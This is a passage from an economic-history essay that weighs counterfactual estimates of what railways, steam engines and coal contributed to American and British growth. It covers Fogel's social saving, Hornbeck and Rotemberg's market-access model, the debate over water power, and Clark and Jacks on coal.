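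Even Fishlow's figure is a long way from a necessity claim. An income 10 per cent lower is a delay of about five years.

### The critics and the replies

McClelland (1968), in *Railroads, American Growth, and the New Economic History*, argued that neither Fogel nor Fishlow had measured what they claimed to, mainly because they used prices where they needed costs. The estimated saving from railways would be too large if canals overcharged and too small if railways did. Fogel replied in *Notes on the Social Saving Controversy* that boat owners on New York's state canals were in no position to fix prices together, since there were almost as many of them as the 4,749 boats there in January 1883. In 1889 America's state and private canals earned only 1.3 per cent of what they had cost to build. Railways did have a cartel that set the rates for wheat. When Fogel allowed for rail rates above cost,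 the saving on farm freight rose from 1.78 to 1.93 per cent of national product.

A harder problem is that nobody knows what shipping by boat would have cost if boats had also carried the railways' freight. Fogel assumed that the cost per ton would have stayed the same. The Erie Canal, which linked the Great Lakes to New York, carried 3.2 million tons in 1890 and had room for 10 million, but he admitted that the diverted farm goods might have exceeded its capacity. He answered that New York would have built a bigger canal, as it later did. McClelland pointed to the Civil War, when shippers complained of crowding on the Erie and freight rates swung wildly. Fishlow replied, using McClelland's data, that canal traffic doubled between 1859 and 1863 and that rates rose for a time but ended almost where they had started.

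Fogel also tested the effect of higher building costs. Doubling the cost of his 5,000 miles of new canals raised the farm saving from 1.8 to 1.9 per cent. Some of the rivers he relied on may have been too shallow for the extra traffic, and digging another 5,000 miles of canal beside them would have added a further 0.1 per cent.

In 2001 the economists Thomas Holmes and James Schmitz raised a different doubt, described by the Minneapolis Fed. Fogel used the actual water rates of 1890, but by then railways had been competing with boats for decades. Without that competition, Holmes and Schmitz argue, water transport would have been more expensive and less efficient. Everything sent down the Mississippi for export had to pass through the docks at New Orleans. Unionised dockers at such places earned two to three times as much an hour as other freight handlers, and their unions kept slow working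 methods. Between 1885 and 1905, as cotton moved to the railways, some New Orleans unions changed their rules so that work went 20 per cent faster.

High dock wages mostly move money from shippers to dockers, and Fogel saw canal monopolies the same way. Wasted labour is a real loss, though, and his figures leave it out. Holmes and Schmitz expected the railways' true contribution to be "much larger" than 5 per cent, but gave no estimate. Judging by Fogel's own numbers, waste on the long hauls is probably too small to raise the figure that much. Doubling the cost of moving cargo between vessels adds only $16 million, and doubling every water freight charge adds about $49 million. Together that is about half of 1 per cent of national product. A much larger figure would have to come from other freight, or from the effects of expensive transport on the rest of the economy.

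Those wider effects include the economies of scale that David thought could be worth ten times the social saving. Fogel answered with the best example he could find, Bessemer steel. Large plants made it more cheaply than the small firms using the rival open-hearth process, and they depended on railways as customers. He estimated that the country gained at most $7 million from these economies of scale, or 0.06 per cent of national product. In farming, the extra transport costs without railways would have drawn resources away and left the sector about 7 per cent smaller. At the economies of scale that Fogel and Stanley Engerman had estimated for slave plantations, that would have cost roughly 0.1 per cent of national product.

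These answers are fair for steel and wheat but less convincing for mail-order firms such as Sears and other businesses that sold nationwide, because nobody had measured what those businesses gained. Crafts and Abay Mulatu later studied one part of the question, how much British firms gained from being able to locate near one another. Leunig reports that they found this gain was small in 1911 because Britain already had good water transport.

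Boyd and Walton's correction for demand, which Fogel accepted in 1979, reduces the estimated saving from railways. For rail passengers, assuming a demand elasticity of 1 cuts the saving by 45 per cent.

Most of these corrections are small compared with the effect of choosing a different alternative to the railways. Allowing for railway cartels added 0.15 points to the farm saving, and allowing for more expensive canals added 0.1. Assuming that Americans had kept improving their waterways, instead of leaving them as they were in 1890, lowered the alpha estimate by 1.6 points.

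### Railways as buyers of iron and coal

The social saving measures the value of railways only as carriers. Rostow also thought they had created modern industry by buying so much iron, coal and machinery, and Fogel tested this. According to Davis's summary of Fogel's results, railways accounted for 17 per cent of the growth in iron output in the two decades before the Civil War, less than 5 per cent for coal, barely 5 per cent for lumber, less than 1 per cent for machinery and less than 3 per cent for manufacturing as a whole. Many of the rails came from abroad, and mills made others by re-rolling worn ones.

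The economic historian Douglass North calculated that in 1860 American makers of iron stoves added as much value as American makers of rails. In Davis's view, it would make as much sense to credit the iron industry's growth to stoves as to railways. But the figures stop in 1860, before the boom in steel rails, and the railways' share of iron was already rising by then.

### Railways in other countries

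Historians have repeated Fogel's calculation for many countries. The table shows savings on freight as a percentage of national income, calculated on the assumption that demand does not respond to price. The main figures for Colombia and China come from Leunig and the others from Crafts.

| Country | Year | Saving | Other estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1859 | 3.7 | |
| United States | 1890 | 4.7 | at least 10 |
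| England and Wales | 1865 | 4.1 | |
| England and Wales | 1890 | 10.2 | |
| France | 1872 | 5.8 | |
| Spain | 1878 | 6.5 | 2.4, 7.5 |
| Spain | 1912 | 18.5 | 7.0, 11 |
| India | 1900 | 9.0 | |
| Russia | 1907 | 4.6 | |
| Mexico | 1910 | 31.5 | 24.9 to 38.5 |
| Argentina | 1913 | 26.0 | |
| Brazil | 1913 | 18.0 | 38.0 |
| Colombia | 1924 | 4.8 | |
| China | 1933 | 0.5 | |

The usual reading is that railways were worth most where water transport was poor. England had canals and a long coast, and in 1910 ships still carried almost 60 per cent of Britain's domestic freight, measured in ton-miles. In Mexico, Argentina and Brazil, the alternative to railways was mostly carts and pack animals. The historian John Coatsworth titled his article on Mexico "Indispensable Railroads in a Backward Economy".

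Estimates for Spain show how easily such comparisons can change. The first estimate of the saving from railways in 1878 was 11.9 per cent of national income. It relied on a Victorian writer's figure for Spanish income that was far too low, and better national accounts reduced it to about 6.5 per cent. Herranz-Loncán then found that road transport had cost much less than historians believed. Crafts reports that this cut the saving to 2.4 per cent for 1878, and from 18.5 to 7.0 per cent for 1912. Leunig gives Herranz-Loncán's results as 7.5 and 11 per cent, perhaps because he restated some studies so that all of them assumed fixed demand.

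Historians of Spain already had reason to doubt estimates that railways saved the country almost a fifth of its income, because many lines carried little traffic and the companies were often in financial trouble. Herranz-Loncán used growth accounting instead and found that railways contributed less to growth in Spain than in Britain, mainly because they made up such a small part of the Spanish economy.

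Low traffic may also explain the low figures for Russia, Colombia and China, where Leunig would have expected railways to be worth a great deal. A country with terrible roads will still show a small saving if it builds few lines or trades little within its borders. Leunig suggests historians should also report the saving per mile of track, so that readers can tell whether a small saving reflects a poor rail network or good alternative transport.

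The estimates are also for different years. England's saving was 4.1 per cent in 1865 but 10.2 per cent in 1890, and the later figure was extrapolated from the earlier one using the railways' productivity growth. The historian William Summerhill produced both estimates for Brazil, using different assumptions about what freight would have cost without trains.

The United States shows most clearly how much the estimated saving from railways depends on the alternative they are compared with. Fogel put the saving at over a third of national income if the only alternative was wagons, close to the figure for Mexico. His estimate fell to under 5 per cent when he included the lakes, rivers and canals that Americans already had and the canals they could have dug. On these figures American growth did not need the railway, largely because the country had good waterways, so the result does not carry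 over to places without them.

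## Why did later studies of the same railways find losses up to ten times as large?

Fogel estimated that the United States would have lost 2.7 per cent of its national product in 1890 if farmers had had no railways. *Growth Off the Rails* (Hornbeck and Rotemberg, 2024) put the loss for the same year at about 27 per cent of GDP. The two estimates differ mainly on how well the rest of the economy worked and how many people would have lived in the United States without railways. Their freight costs are nearly the same, because Hornbeck and Rotemberg took their rates from Fogel's book.

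### Market access

By 1890 railways ran almost everywhere, so economists can't simply compare counties that had them with counties that didn't. A new line could also harm a county it never reached, by letting distant rivals sell to that county's customers. Donaldson and Hornbeck dealt with both problems by measuring each county's market access, which is how cheaply it could trade with all other places, weighted by their size.

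They mapped the country's railways and navigable waterways and worked out the cheapest freight route between every pair of counties. A ton cost 0.63 cents a mile by rail, 0.49 cents by water and 23.1 cents by wagon, plus 50 cents each time it moved on or off a train or boat. The market access of a county *o* is then

MA(*o*) = sum over all other counties *d* of population(*d*) / τ^θ

Here τ is the delivered price of goods sent from *o* to *d* divided by their price at the factory gate, and θ measures how sharply trade falls as delivery gets more expensive.

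With railways, a ton of freight between a farming county and a city of a million people might go ten miles by wagon and 500 by train, at a cost of about $6.50 including two transfers. Without them, it would go forty miles by wagon and 700 by boat, and cost about $13.70. Almost all of the extra cost comes from the additional thirty miles by wagon. Hornbeck and Rotemberg later estimated that the average ton of goods was worth about $39 and that θ was about 3. On those figures, the city with railways adds as much to the county's market access as 620,000 people would if delivery were free. Without railways, it adds as much as 400,000 would.

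Donaldson and Hornbeck found that farmland values between 1870 and 1890 rose most where market access rose most. Land should capture the gain because it can't move. When a county becomes a better place to farm, people and money arrive until the extra earnings have gone into rent. Using this relationship, they estimated that removing every railway in 1890 would have cut the value of American farmland by 60 per cent. Farmland earned only 5.35 per cent of national product that year, so the loss was

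0.60 × 5.35 ≈ 3.2 per cent

This is close to Fogel's figure, although the method is very different, but it counts only the loss to landowners. Donaldson and Hornbeck assumed that workers could always find an equally good living abroad, and in their model the population is 58 per cent smaller without railways.

### Factories that were too small

Both the social saving and the land-value method assume that the economy was already using labour and materials where they were worth most. Hornbeck and Rotemberg checked this with figures for 1,802 counties from the Census of Manufactures for 1860, 1870 and 1880, which recorded sales, wages, materials and capital.

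On average, manufacturers spent about 80 cents on inputs for every dollar of sales. With full competition, and costs per unit that don't depend on scale, they would have spent the whole dollar. Hornbeck and Rotemberg interpret the 20-cent gap as the result of distortions, which are market failures that keep a business from using an input up to the point where its extra value equals its cost. A factory owner might limit output to keep the price up, or might be unable to borrow money to buy more iron. In either case, another dollar spent on inputs would have added about $1.25 to sales.

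They then compared counties within the same state. Where market access grew by an extra 24 per cent between 1860 and 1880, sales rose by about 19 per cent more than elsewhere. Spending on labour and materials rose by nearly as much. There were more factories, but they got little or no better at turning inputs into output, and the gap between sales and costs did not shrink. Since every dollar of sales left a surplus after costs, the total surplus rose by about 20 per cent.

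Hornbeck and Rotemberg call this surplus "aggregate productivity". The term can mislead, because the surplus can grow without any improvement in production methods. A country only has to produce more of something that is worth more than it costs to make.

The 20-cent gap is the weak point in the argument, because any cost that the census missed, such as rent on hired equipment, would look like a distortion. When Hornbeck and Rotemberg tripled the cost of capital, about three-quarters of the effect remained. They also found that counties with more lending capital in nationally chartered banks tended to have smaller distortions in labour and capital, which suggests that at least some of the gap was real. The gap wasn't unusually large, either, since they estimated one of about 30 cents for American manufacturing in 1997.

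### When a social saving stops being an upper bound

Suppose a stove costs a factory $7 in iron, coal and labour to make, and delivery costs $1 by rail or $3 by canal. The factory sells 100 stoves a year by rail, so the social saving from the railway is $2 × 100 = $200.

If the factory sells at cost, a delivered stove costs $8 by rail and $10 by canal. Without the railway, only buyers who value a stove at between $8 and $10 stop buying. No buyer loses more than $2, so the country can't lose more than $200.

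Now suppose the factory has little competition and charges $3 more than its costs, so the stove sells for $11 by rail and $13 by canal. If 40 buyers don't buy at the higher price, the country loses at least $120, because each of those stoves was worth at least $11 to its buyer and cost $8 to make and deliver by rail. The other 60 stoves cost $2 more each to deliver, which adds $120. The total loss is at least $240, which is more than the social saving.

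The result depends on what happens to the iron, coal and labour that went into the 40 lost stoves. The example assumes that they are worth only $7 a stove in any other use. If they go to another American factory that also sells at $3 above cost, the country recovers the $120, the total falls to $200 or less, and the social saving is again an upper bound. If the workers never came to America, they can't work in another factory there, and the country loses the $120.

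Economies of scale, which David had raised against Fogel, can also make the loss larger than the upper bound. So can the gains that people make by working near one another, as the economists Treb Allen and Costas Arkolakis showed in 2022.

### The missing population

The county comparisons can't give a national total, because a well-connected county may have drawn its workers from a badly connected one. To estimate the total, Hornbeck and Rotemberg used a model in which 2,722 counties trade with each other and workers move to wherever wages buy the most. They removed the railways from the model, kept the waterways and wagons, and tried several assumptions about how large the country's population would have been without railways. The table gives the loss of surplus as a percentage of GDP.

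| Fall in population | Reason for choosing it | Loss of surplus | Fall in real wages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 66% | Workers leave, or never come, until wages buy as much as before | 26.7% | 0% |
| 51% | Workers respond as strongly as they did within America over ten years | 20.1% | 12.8% |
| 33% | No immigrants or white American-born children of immigrants | 14.2% | 22.1% |
| 15% | No immigrants | 9.0% | 28.7% |
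| 0% | Nobody leaves | 5.5% | 32.7% |

About four-fifths of the 26.7 per cent loss comes from fewer inputs being at work in the country. That part is roughly the product of three numbers. Sales across the economy add up to 1.6 times GDP, because businesses sell to one another. For every dollar of sales, inputs were worth about 13 cents more than they cost. And with 66 per cent fewer people, the use of inputs falls by about two-thirds, or 1.11 in logarithms:

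1.6 × 0.132 × 1.11 ≈ 0.234, or a loss of about 21 per cent

The rest comes from inputs moving to counties where they were worth less. This movement is also why the country loses 5.5 per cent when nobody leaves.

A fall of 66 per cent seems too large, since it is twice what the country would have lost if none of the immigrants living there in 1890 had come or had children there. Hornbeck and Rotemberg expect the true figure to lie between their extremes. Their 51 per cent is probably too high as well, because it is easier to move from Ohio to Kansas than from Germany to Ohio.

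Other choices matter less. The 26.7 per cent estimate falls to 16.5 per cent if only manufacturing had distortions, and ranges from 23 to 36 per cent depending on the average value of a ton of goods. The model also overstates how much activity responded to market access, with sales rising by 26 per cent, compared with 19 per cent in the census.

### Is a smaller economy a poorer one?

ITIF (2020), a technology think tank, reported an early draft's result as a 24.8 per cent fall in GDP without railways. But in the published model GDP falls by much more, because the population is two-thirds smaller. The 27 per cent is the surplus that the missing people's work would have created, as a share of actual GDP.

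Output per worker barely changes in that case. In the model, a county's wage bill is a fixed share of its sales, so if wages buy as much as before, sales per worker must be worth as much as before. The country makes about a third as much with about a third as many people. The model assumes the missing workers earn an equally good living elsewhere, but what they make there doesn't count towards the American total. The losers are American landowners and the people who would have collected the surplus. The largest estimate of what railways did for the American economy therefore gives almost no information about whether they made the average American richer.

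The case where nobody leaves is better for that question. The 5.5 per cent loss in that case covers only workers and materials ending up in the wrong counties, so Hornbeck and Rotemberg add Fogel's 2.7 per cent for the direct cost of worse transport. The total is about 8 per cent, which is three times Fogel's estimate and a little over four years of growth at 2 per cent a year.

But real wages fall by 32.7 per cent in the same case, equal to about twenty years of growth. Distortions in farming explain little of this, since the fall is almost the same (32.9 per cent) without them. Wages fall because goods cost more to deliver and people crowd into the places that still have cheap transport. This suggests that the model's own direct loss from bad transport is far larger than the 2.7 per cent borrowed from Fogel, and the two are hard to reconcile. One likely reason for the larger loss is that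 factories in the model buy materials from one another, so higher freight costs raise the price of the same goods several times before they reach a customer.

### Fogel's canals, and someone else's

Hornbeck and Rotemberg also estimated the losses if the 5,000 miles of canals that Fogel proposed had replaced the railways. Hornbeck's lecture *Amplified Gains from Transportation Infrastructure Investments* (2025) puts the loss at 24 per cent of GDP with the canals and 27 per cent without them. If nobody leaves, the canals reduce the loss of surplus from 5.5 to 4.4 per cent and the fall in wages from 32.7 to 29.0 per cent. Donaldson and Hornbeck had already found that neither these canals nor better country roads would have done much to protect the value of farmland.

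Fogel expected the canals to do better because he asked whether they put a farm within 40 miles of water, close enough for it to survive. Market access also depends on the cost of covering those 40 miles. Carting a ton that far cost $9.24, enough to send it more than 1,400 miles by train, so a canal could save a farm from abandonment and still leave it with poor access to markets.

In the model, if the country had kept its railways but paid twice as much to use them, the loss would have been 8.7 per cent instead of 26.7. A substitute twice as expensive as the railway could therefore have delivered two-thirds of the gain, provided it reached nearly everywhere and was much cheaper than a wagon.

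Fogel chose the canals himself, while Swisher let canal companies choose them in a model of the American economy in 1861. Each company builds the links between cities that will earn it the most, and trade between two cities falls as freight costs rise. Without railways, the companies build six times as many canal links as there really were, but output is still about 45 per cent lower than it actually was. With railways but no canals, output is 49 per cent lower. Swisher concludes that the country needed both, because each was cheap to build in places where the other was expensive.

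The 45 per cent is a poor guide to what Americans would have lost. Swisher calls his estimates an upper bound because he treats better transport as the only source of growth. When he puts his canals into Fogel's method, the loss is under 10 per cent, so most of his result comes from how he turns freight costs into output. He fits a trade equation to the output of different places in 1861 and assumes that good transport caused the differences. Some of the causation must have run the other way, since investors built railways and canals to places that were already rich. The companies in his model also build too few links, because they can't charge for the benefits that a new link brings to trade elsewhere on the network. Governments could pay for such links, as New York did with the Erie Canal.

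### Slower growth or none

These studies overturn the idea that Fogel's small figure is an upper limit. Hornbeck said in his lecture that "social savings are not a meaningful upper bound", and he is right if the distortions were close to as large as he and Rotemberg measured. The case that railways sped up American growth is much stronger than it was in 1964.

These larger losses don't show that growth needed railways. If income per person in 1890 had been a third lower without them, as wages are estimated to have been if nobody left, it would still have grown by about 1.3 per cent a year from 1830, instead of 2 per cent. Hornbeck and Rotemberg attribute only about a fifth of the growth in manufacturing productivity to the lines built after 1860.

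In Hornbeck and Rotemberg's comparison, Americans without railways also have few alternatives. The $8 billion that investors had put into railways, about two-thirds of a year's national product, isn't invested elsewhere. No one tries to fix the distortions either, though Hornbeck and Rotemberg estimate that removing them all would have raised productivity by 30 per cent even with the same population. Railways brought gains by helping undersized factories expand, and better banks or more competition might have achieved some of the same gains.

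Other omissions could make the true loss larger. The model covers only 1890 and assumes that each county would have the same technical skill with or without railways. Nagy (2023), in *Hinterlands, City Formation and Growth*, instead models growth over time, with places turning into farmland or cities. The most important question for a necessity claim is whether bigger markets led people to invent more. If they did, the gap between the economies with and without railways would have kept widening after 1890. Hornbeck and Rotemberg cite mixed evidence on this. Elisabeth Perlman found that patenting rose with the railways, but partly because people filed more patents of lower quality.

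## Did British industrialisation need the steam engine?

Steam engines pumped water out of British mines long before they pulled trains. The early ones, named after Thomas Newcomen, could only push a piston up and down, and they burned a lot of coal. In 1769 James Watt patented an engine that used less coal, and in 1784 a version that could turn a wheel and so drive machinery. Cotton factories spread across northern England in the same decades, and many people have assumed that Watt's engine made possible the Industrial Revolution, the rise of factory production in Britain between about 1760 and 1840.

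In 1978 the economic historian Nick von Tunzelmann calculated what steam was worth to Britain in 1800. Leunig reports that Britain's steam engines had a total social saving of about 0.2 per cent of GDP, about half of it from Watt's improvements. If mines and mills had used only Newcomen's engines, national income would have been about 0.1 per cent lower. British output per worker was growing by about 0.4 per cent a year, so losing 0.2 per cent would have delayed the rise in living standards by about six months. At 2 per cent growth a year, the delay would have been five weeks.

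Even roads seem to have been worth more. The economic historian Dan Bogart valued the turnpike trusts, which improved roads and charged travellers a toll. He found that a turnpike raised property income in a parish by around 20 per cent. A little over half of parishes had one by 1815, so property income in the whole country was 11 per cent higher, and property income was about 15 per cent of national income:

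0.11 × 15 ≈ 1.65 per cent of national income

Bogart's figure for turnpikes is eight times the figure for steam, a gap Leunig finds implausible. Bogart's method may explain part of it, because he worked from property income, and a parish with a good road may have taken some of its new business from parishes without one. But the main reason is probably timing, since turnpikes had spread over most of a century, while Watt's engines supplied only about 12,000 horsepower in 1800.

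### Steam and water, 1760 to 1907

The historian John Kanefsky made the fullest count of Britain's power sources. *Steam as a General Purpose Technology* (Crafts, 2003) reproduces his figures, which leave out internal combustion engines.

| Year | Steam (horsepower) | Water | Wind | Steam's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1760 | 5,000 | 70,000 | 10,000 | 6% |
| 1800 | 35,000 | 120,000 | 15,000 | 21% |
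| 1830 | 160,000 | 160,000 | 20,000 | 47% |
| 1870 | 2,060,000 | 230,000 | 10,000 | 90% |
| 1907 | 9,659,000 | 178,000 | 5,000 | 98% |

Steam did not supply as much power as water until 1830, sixty years after Watt's first patent. Mill owners more than doubled the country's water power between 1760 and 1830 and kept adding to it afterwards. According to Malm's *The Origins of Fossil Capital* (2013), the cotton industry, which Watt saw as his natural market, had 84 of his firm's engines and around a thousand water wheels in 1800. The Robinson brothers, who in 1786 were the first to drive cotton-spinning machinery with a rotary engine, found the coal too expensive and returned to water power.

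For steam, unlike the railways, we have several decades of real history in which the technology hardly mattered. Britain built its first cotton factories in those decades and powered them mostly with water. Crafts (2002), in *Productivity Growth in the Industrial Revolution*, notes von Tunzelmann's finding that inventors had developed all the famous textile machines of the period for power sources other than steam. The start of British industrialisation clearly did not need Watt's engine. It is much harder to say whether industrialisation could have continued without steam.

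### Eighty years from patent to main effect

Watt's engines worked at low pressure. High-pressure engines need far less coal, but they need boilers that don't burst, which engineers took decades to develop. Cornish tin mines used high pressure early in the nineteenth century because coal was so expensive there. High pressure did not pay in textile mills until the early 1840s, after the invention of the Lancashire boiler. Watt's engine burned less than half as much coal per horsepower as Newcomen's. The high-pressure engines of the mid-century burned two-fifths as much as Watt's, and the best engines of the early twentieth century burned two-fifths as much as those.

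Costs followed the same path. In a Manchester cotton mill, where coal was cheap, a horsepower of steam cost £20.40 a year in both 1800 and 1830. The cost then fell to £13.40 in 1850, £8 in 1870 and £4 in 1910.

Crafts used growth accounting to estimate steam's contribution to the growth of output per worker. The table gives his results in percentage points a year.

| Period | Stationary engines | Railways | Total |
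|---|---|---|---|
| 1760–1800 | 0.01 | none | 0.01 |
| 1800–30 | 0.02 | none | 0.02 |
| 1830–50 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.20 |
| 1850–70 | 0.12 | 0.26 | 0.38 |
| 1870–1910 | 0.14 | 0.07 | 0.21 |

Steam had its main effect about 80 years after Watt's patent, and most of that effect came from trains. Even in 1850–70, steam accounted for only about a third of the roughly 1.2 per cent annual growth in output per worker. Crafts concludes that steam's impact was at no time "large enough to dominate".

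The figures leave out spillovers, which were probably small before 1850 and larger afterwards. The Corliss engine, which reached Britain in 1861, supplied smooth, continuous power and made it easier to run large factories close together. Steamships cut the cost of foreign trade and let countries specialise more. If Crafts could have included these gains, they would have raised the later totals and made the early ones look smaller by comparison.

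The slowdown in British growth in the late nineteenth century is weak evidence that growth depended on steam. Some historians have argued that growth slowed because the gains from steam were running out. But Crafts found that steam's contribution to TFP growth fell by only about 0.1 percentage points a year after 1870, and nearly all of that fall came from railways. In industry, the contribution of new engines rose from 0.11 percentage points a year in 1830–70 to 0.20 in 1870–1910, even as growth in output per worker slowed from 1.5 to 0.8 per cent a year.

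### What steam was worth at later dates

Crafts's calculation for 1870–1910 shows what such estimates do and don't measure. In the prices of 1900, a horsepower of steam cost £7.90 a year in 1870 and £4.00 in 1910. Multiplying the saving by the horsepower in use gives

£3.90 × 9.659 million ≈ £37.7 million

which was 1.84 per cent of GDP, or about 0.05 points of growth a year over the forty years. This is the saving from using the engines of 1910 instead of those of 1870. It tells us what forty years of improvement were worth, but not what Britain would have lost with no engines at all.

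To find that, we would have to replace the £7.90 with the yearly cost of getting the same power some other way. If that cost had been £16, four times as much as steam, the social saving would be 5.7 per cent of GDP, or a little under 4 per cent if the price elasticity of demand for power was 0.5. If the alternative had cost ten times as much as steam, the social saving would be 17 per cent, or about 8 per cent with the same elasticity. These prices are only illustrations, but they show that the result depends mostly on the cost of the alternative.

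Adding up Crafts's yearly figures shows roughly how steam's importance grew. In the next table, the middle column gives steam's total contribution in growth accounting. The last column leaves out the contribution of capital, as the social saving does, so it is a better guide to whether growth needed steam.

| By this year | Added to output per worker since 1760 | Part due to lower costs alone |
|---|---|---|
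| 1800 | 0.4% | 0.2% |
| 1830 | 1% | 0.2% |
| 1850 | 5% | 1% |
| 1870 | 13% | 5% |
| 1910 | 21% | 9% |

Estimates for 1830 show that steam hardly mattered, while those for 1910 show a loss of about eight years' growth at the British rate of the time. Both can be right, and neither is close to stagnation. The 1910 estimate is less secure because it assumes that, without better engines, power would have stayed as cheap as it was when steam first came into use. This is reasonable if Britain still had plenty of good rivers to build on, but far too optimistic if it had run out.

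### Could water power have grown instead?

In 1983 Robert Gordon compared the water power that textile mills used in 1838 with what eleven English rivers could have supplied. Malm reports that mills used 3.4 per cent of the potential of the Irwell, which runs through Manchester, and 7.2 per cent of the potential of the Spodden, the most heavily used of the eleven. On these figures the industry could have grown many times over without steam.

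Jonell, Jones and colleagues (2024), in *Limited waterpower contributed to rise of steam power in British "Cottonopolis"*, repeated the exercise for the whole of Britain with much finer maps, a catalogue of more than 26,000 mill sites and the complete factory returns for 1838. They allowed for the dry climate of the early nineteenth century and left out high moorland, because hardly any mills had been built more than 300 metres above sea level. Nationally, they agreed with Gordon. No county used more than 14 per cent of its water power, and most used less than 2 per cent. Rivers could have met most of the textile industry's power needs in 1838, even if water power had also replaced its steam engines.

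Around Manchester, mills on the Irwell used about 40 per cent of the river's potential water power. On some of its tributaries the figure ranged from 41 to 153 per cent, so on the busiest streams the wheels could not all have run at full power at once. These percentages assume that a wheel turned 40 per cent of the river's energy into useful work. Even with perfectly efficient wheels that used all the water, mills on the Spodden would have been using 57 per cent of its potential. Modern engineers find that the cost of adding more water power rises steeply once use of a river basin passes a threshold of between 24 and 40 per cent of its potential.

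Mill owners there also used steam engines to pump water back up so that it could turn their water wheels again. At least 213 engines in British industry had done this by 1800. Of the 64 that historians have linked to cotton mills, 24 were in the hills and towns around Manchester. From 1833 the law limited working hours in all textile mills, so an owner who lost a day to drought could no longer easily make it up.

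Malm disagrees that scarcity drove the switch from water to steam. He points out that water was cheaper throughout the period in which cotton manufacturers abandoned it. One estimate for 1840 puts the cost per horsepower in a cotton mill at £59 for water and £86 for steam. The largest water mills of the 1820s produced 300 to 500 horsepower, when even a 60-horsepower steam engine was unusual. Kanefsky thought that water was still cheaper in 1870 wherever a mill could get it. Malm argues that steam gave owners more power over their workers, since a steam mill could stand in a town with plenty of people looking for work. In *Fossil Capital*, he adds that engineers proposed great reservoirs to make fuller use of the rivers, but manufacturers would not cooperate to build them. A critique, *Intermittency, Location and Energy Transitions*, objects that he excuses water for being unreliable and tied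 to one place.

Much of the disagreement is about Kanefsky's condition that a mill could get water at all. A price of £59 doesn't help a manufacturer if other mills already occupy the stream. Some of Malm's best evidence comes from mills that already had a wheel. In 1849 the manager of Quarry Bank, a water-powered mill, calculated that running a 100-horsepower engine instead of his wheel would cost an extra £274 a year. That shows why Quarry Bank kept its wheel, but not what a newcomer would have paid for a new dam, channel and wheel on a worse site.

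*Gaining Steam* (Hornbeck, Hsu and colleagues, 2025) follows American flour and lumber mills through the censuses from 1850 to 1880. New mills were four times as likely to use steam as existing water mills were to switch to it. Switching cost a mill about two months' revenue, and about 90 per cent of that was the loss of dams and channels it had already paid for and could not sell. Many small new mills still chose water because even a small steam engine had high fixed costs, and they then faced the same kind of loss if they switched later. Water power's long survival in Britain therefore isn't proof that it was nearly as good as steam.

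Hornbeck and colleagues also found that milling grew faster in counties with poor water power as steam improved. The loss from having no steam would have been greatest in such places. But flour and lumber were costly to move, so each county needed its own mills, whereas cotton yarn is light and valuable. Without steam, British spinners could have moved to the many valleys that still had spare water, though they would have paid more for transport and lost the benefits of working near Manchester's merchants, machine makers and skilled workers.

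How much the country would have lost in this way also depends on whether Malm is right about the owners' motives. If steam let owners pay the same workers less for the same work, owners gained what workers lost and the country as a whole gained nothing. If steam brought mills closer to people and suppliers, the country did gain, and a comparison of power costs leaves that gain out.

By 1870 water looks like a much weaker substitute for steam. Almost half of all steam power was in mining and cotton, and steam supplied nine times as much power as water. By 1907 it supplied sixty times as much as all of Britain's water wheels had in 1830. Leunig thinks that water eventually could not have replaced all the engines, and that wind and animals would have cost considerably more. Water wheels also could not pull trains, and the estimated saving from rail freight in England and Wales more than doubled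 between 1865 and 1890.

### Britain without coal

Soft Machines' *England's early energy transition to fossil fuels* cites an estimate that steam engines used only a tenth of English coal output in 1800. Most of the rest heated homes, and some went to make iron, bricks, glass, salt and beer. Losing coal would therefore have harmed Britain much more than losing the engine, at least in the early years.

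The historian E. A. Wrigley has argued for decades that growth needed coal. Before coal, he says, people got nearly all their heat and most of their materials from plants, so the supply of land limited what they could make. Smelting 10,000 tons of iron with charcoal took the wood from 100,000 acres. To replace its coal with wood, England would have needed woodland equal to 13 per cent of its land in 1750 (4.3 million acres), 35 per cent in 1800 (11.2 million) and 150 per cent in 1850 (48.1 million). Wrigley calls the switch to coal "a necessary condition for the industrial revolution", though not a sufficient one.

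Those figures show that England could not have grown enough wood to replace its coal. They don't measure how much poorer it would have been without coal, because people could also have imported wood and iron and burned less fuel. To estimate the loss, the economists Gregory Clark and David Jacks first supposed, in a 2004 draft of *Coal and the Industrial Revolution, 1740-1869*, that the coalfields had been in Ireland or the Netherlands. Between a fifth and a third of English coal already reached its buyers by sea. They calculated that if shipping all English coal had cost as much as shipping it from Newcastle to London, the extra cost would have been 3.9 per cent of GDP.

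They then supposed that Europe had no coal at all. English households burned 22 million tons a year in the 1860s, worth about 2 per cent of GDP. Replacing that coal with wood would have taken the yield of 25 million acres of woodland, when England had only 26 million acres of farmland. England could have shipped wood from the huge forests around the Baltic and in Canada, but this would have roughly doubled the cost of heating a home, a loss of about 2 per cent of GDP. Industry used the other 65 per cent of coal, and if it had still burned as much fuel, the loss would have been at least another 4 per cent of GDP.

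According to Fernihough and O'Rourke's *Coal and the European Industrial Revolution* (2014), Clark and Jacks put the total loss at no more than 4 per cent of GDP as late as the 1860s in the published version of *Coal and the Industrial Revolution, 1700–1869* (2007). That loss would have set Britain back by around five years.

Clark and Jacks's calculation is weakest on the price of wood. At the yields they use, replacing all the coal of the 1860s would have taken about 72 million acres of managed forest, nearly three times what households needed, and they show only that foreign forests could have supplied the households. If buying that much wood had pushed fuel to four times the price of coal instead of twice, the same calculation would give a loss of 18 per cent before any correction for demand, or a delay of about seventeen years. Clark and Jacks accept that their calculation becomes less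 reliable the further it moves from the actual economy.

Wrigley's argument is stronger for 1900 than for 1800. In 1800 imports of wood could plausibly have filled the gap. By 1900, according to one estimate that Malm cites, Europe would have needed more than 2.7 times its land area to replace its fossil fuels with wood. Without another source of energy, the loss would have kept growing, as a claim of stagnation requires.

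Clark and Jacks make a stronger case against the idea that new ways of mining coal set off the Industrial Revolution. Output from the north-eastern coalfield grew twelvefold between the 1740s and the 1860s, while the real price of coal in London nearly halved. They attribute the fall to cheaper shipping and lower taxes, because the real price at the pithead did not fall. Landowners' rents are good evidence that people did not expect cheap coal to run out. If they had, owners of cheap seams would have held out for high rents, but rents averaged only about a tenth of the pithead price. One group of mine owners paid £300 a year to keep a colliery near the Tyne closed from 1734 to 1776, which would have made no sense if its coal was about to become scarce. Clark and Jacks estimate that productivity growth in coal mining added 0.002 percentage points a year to British growth, compared with 0.20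 from cotton.

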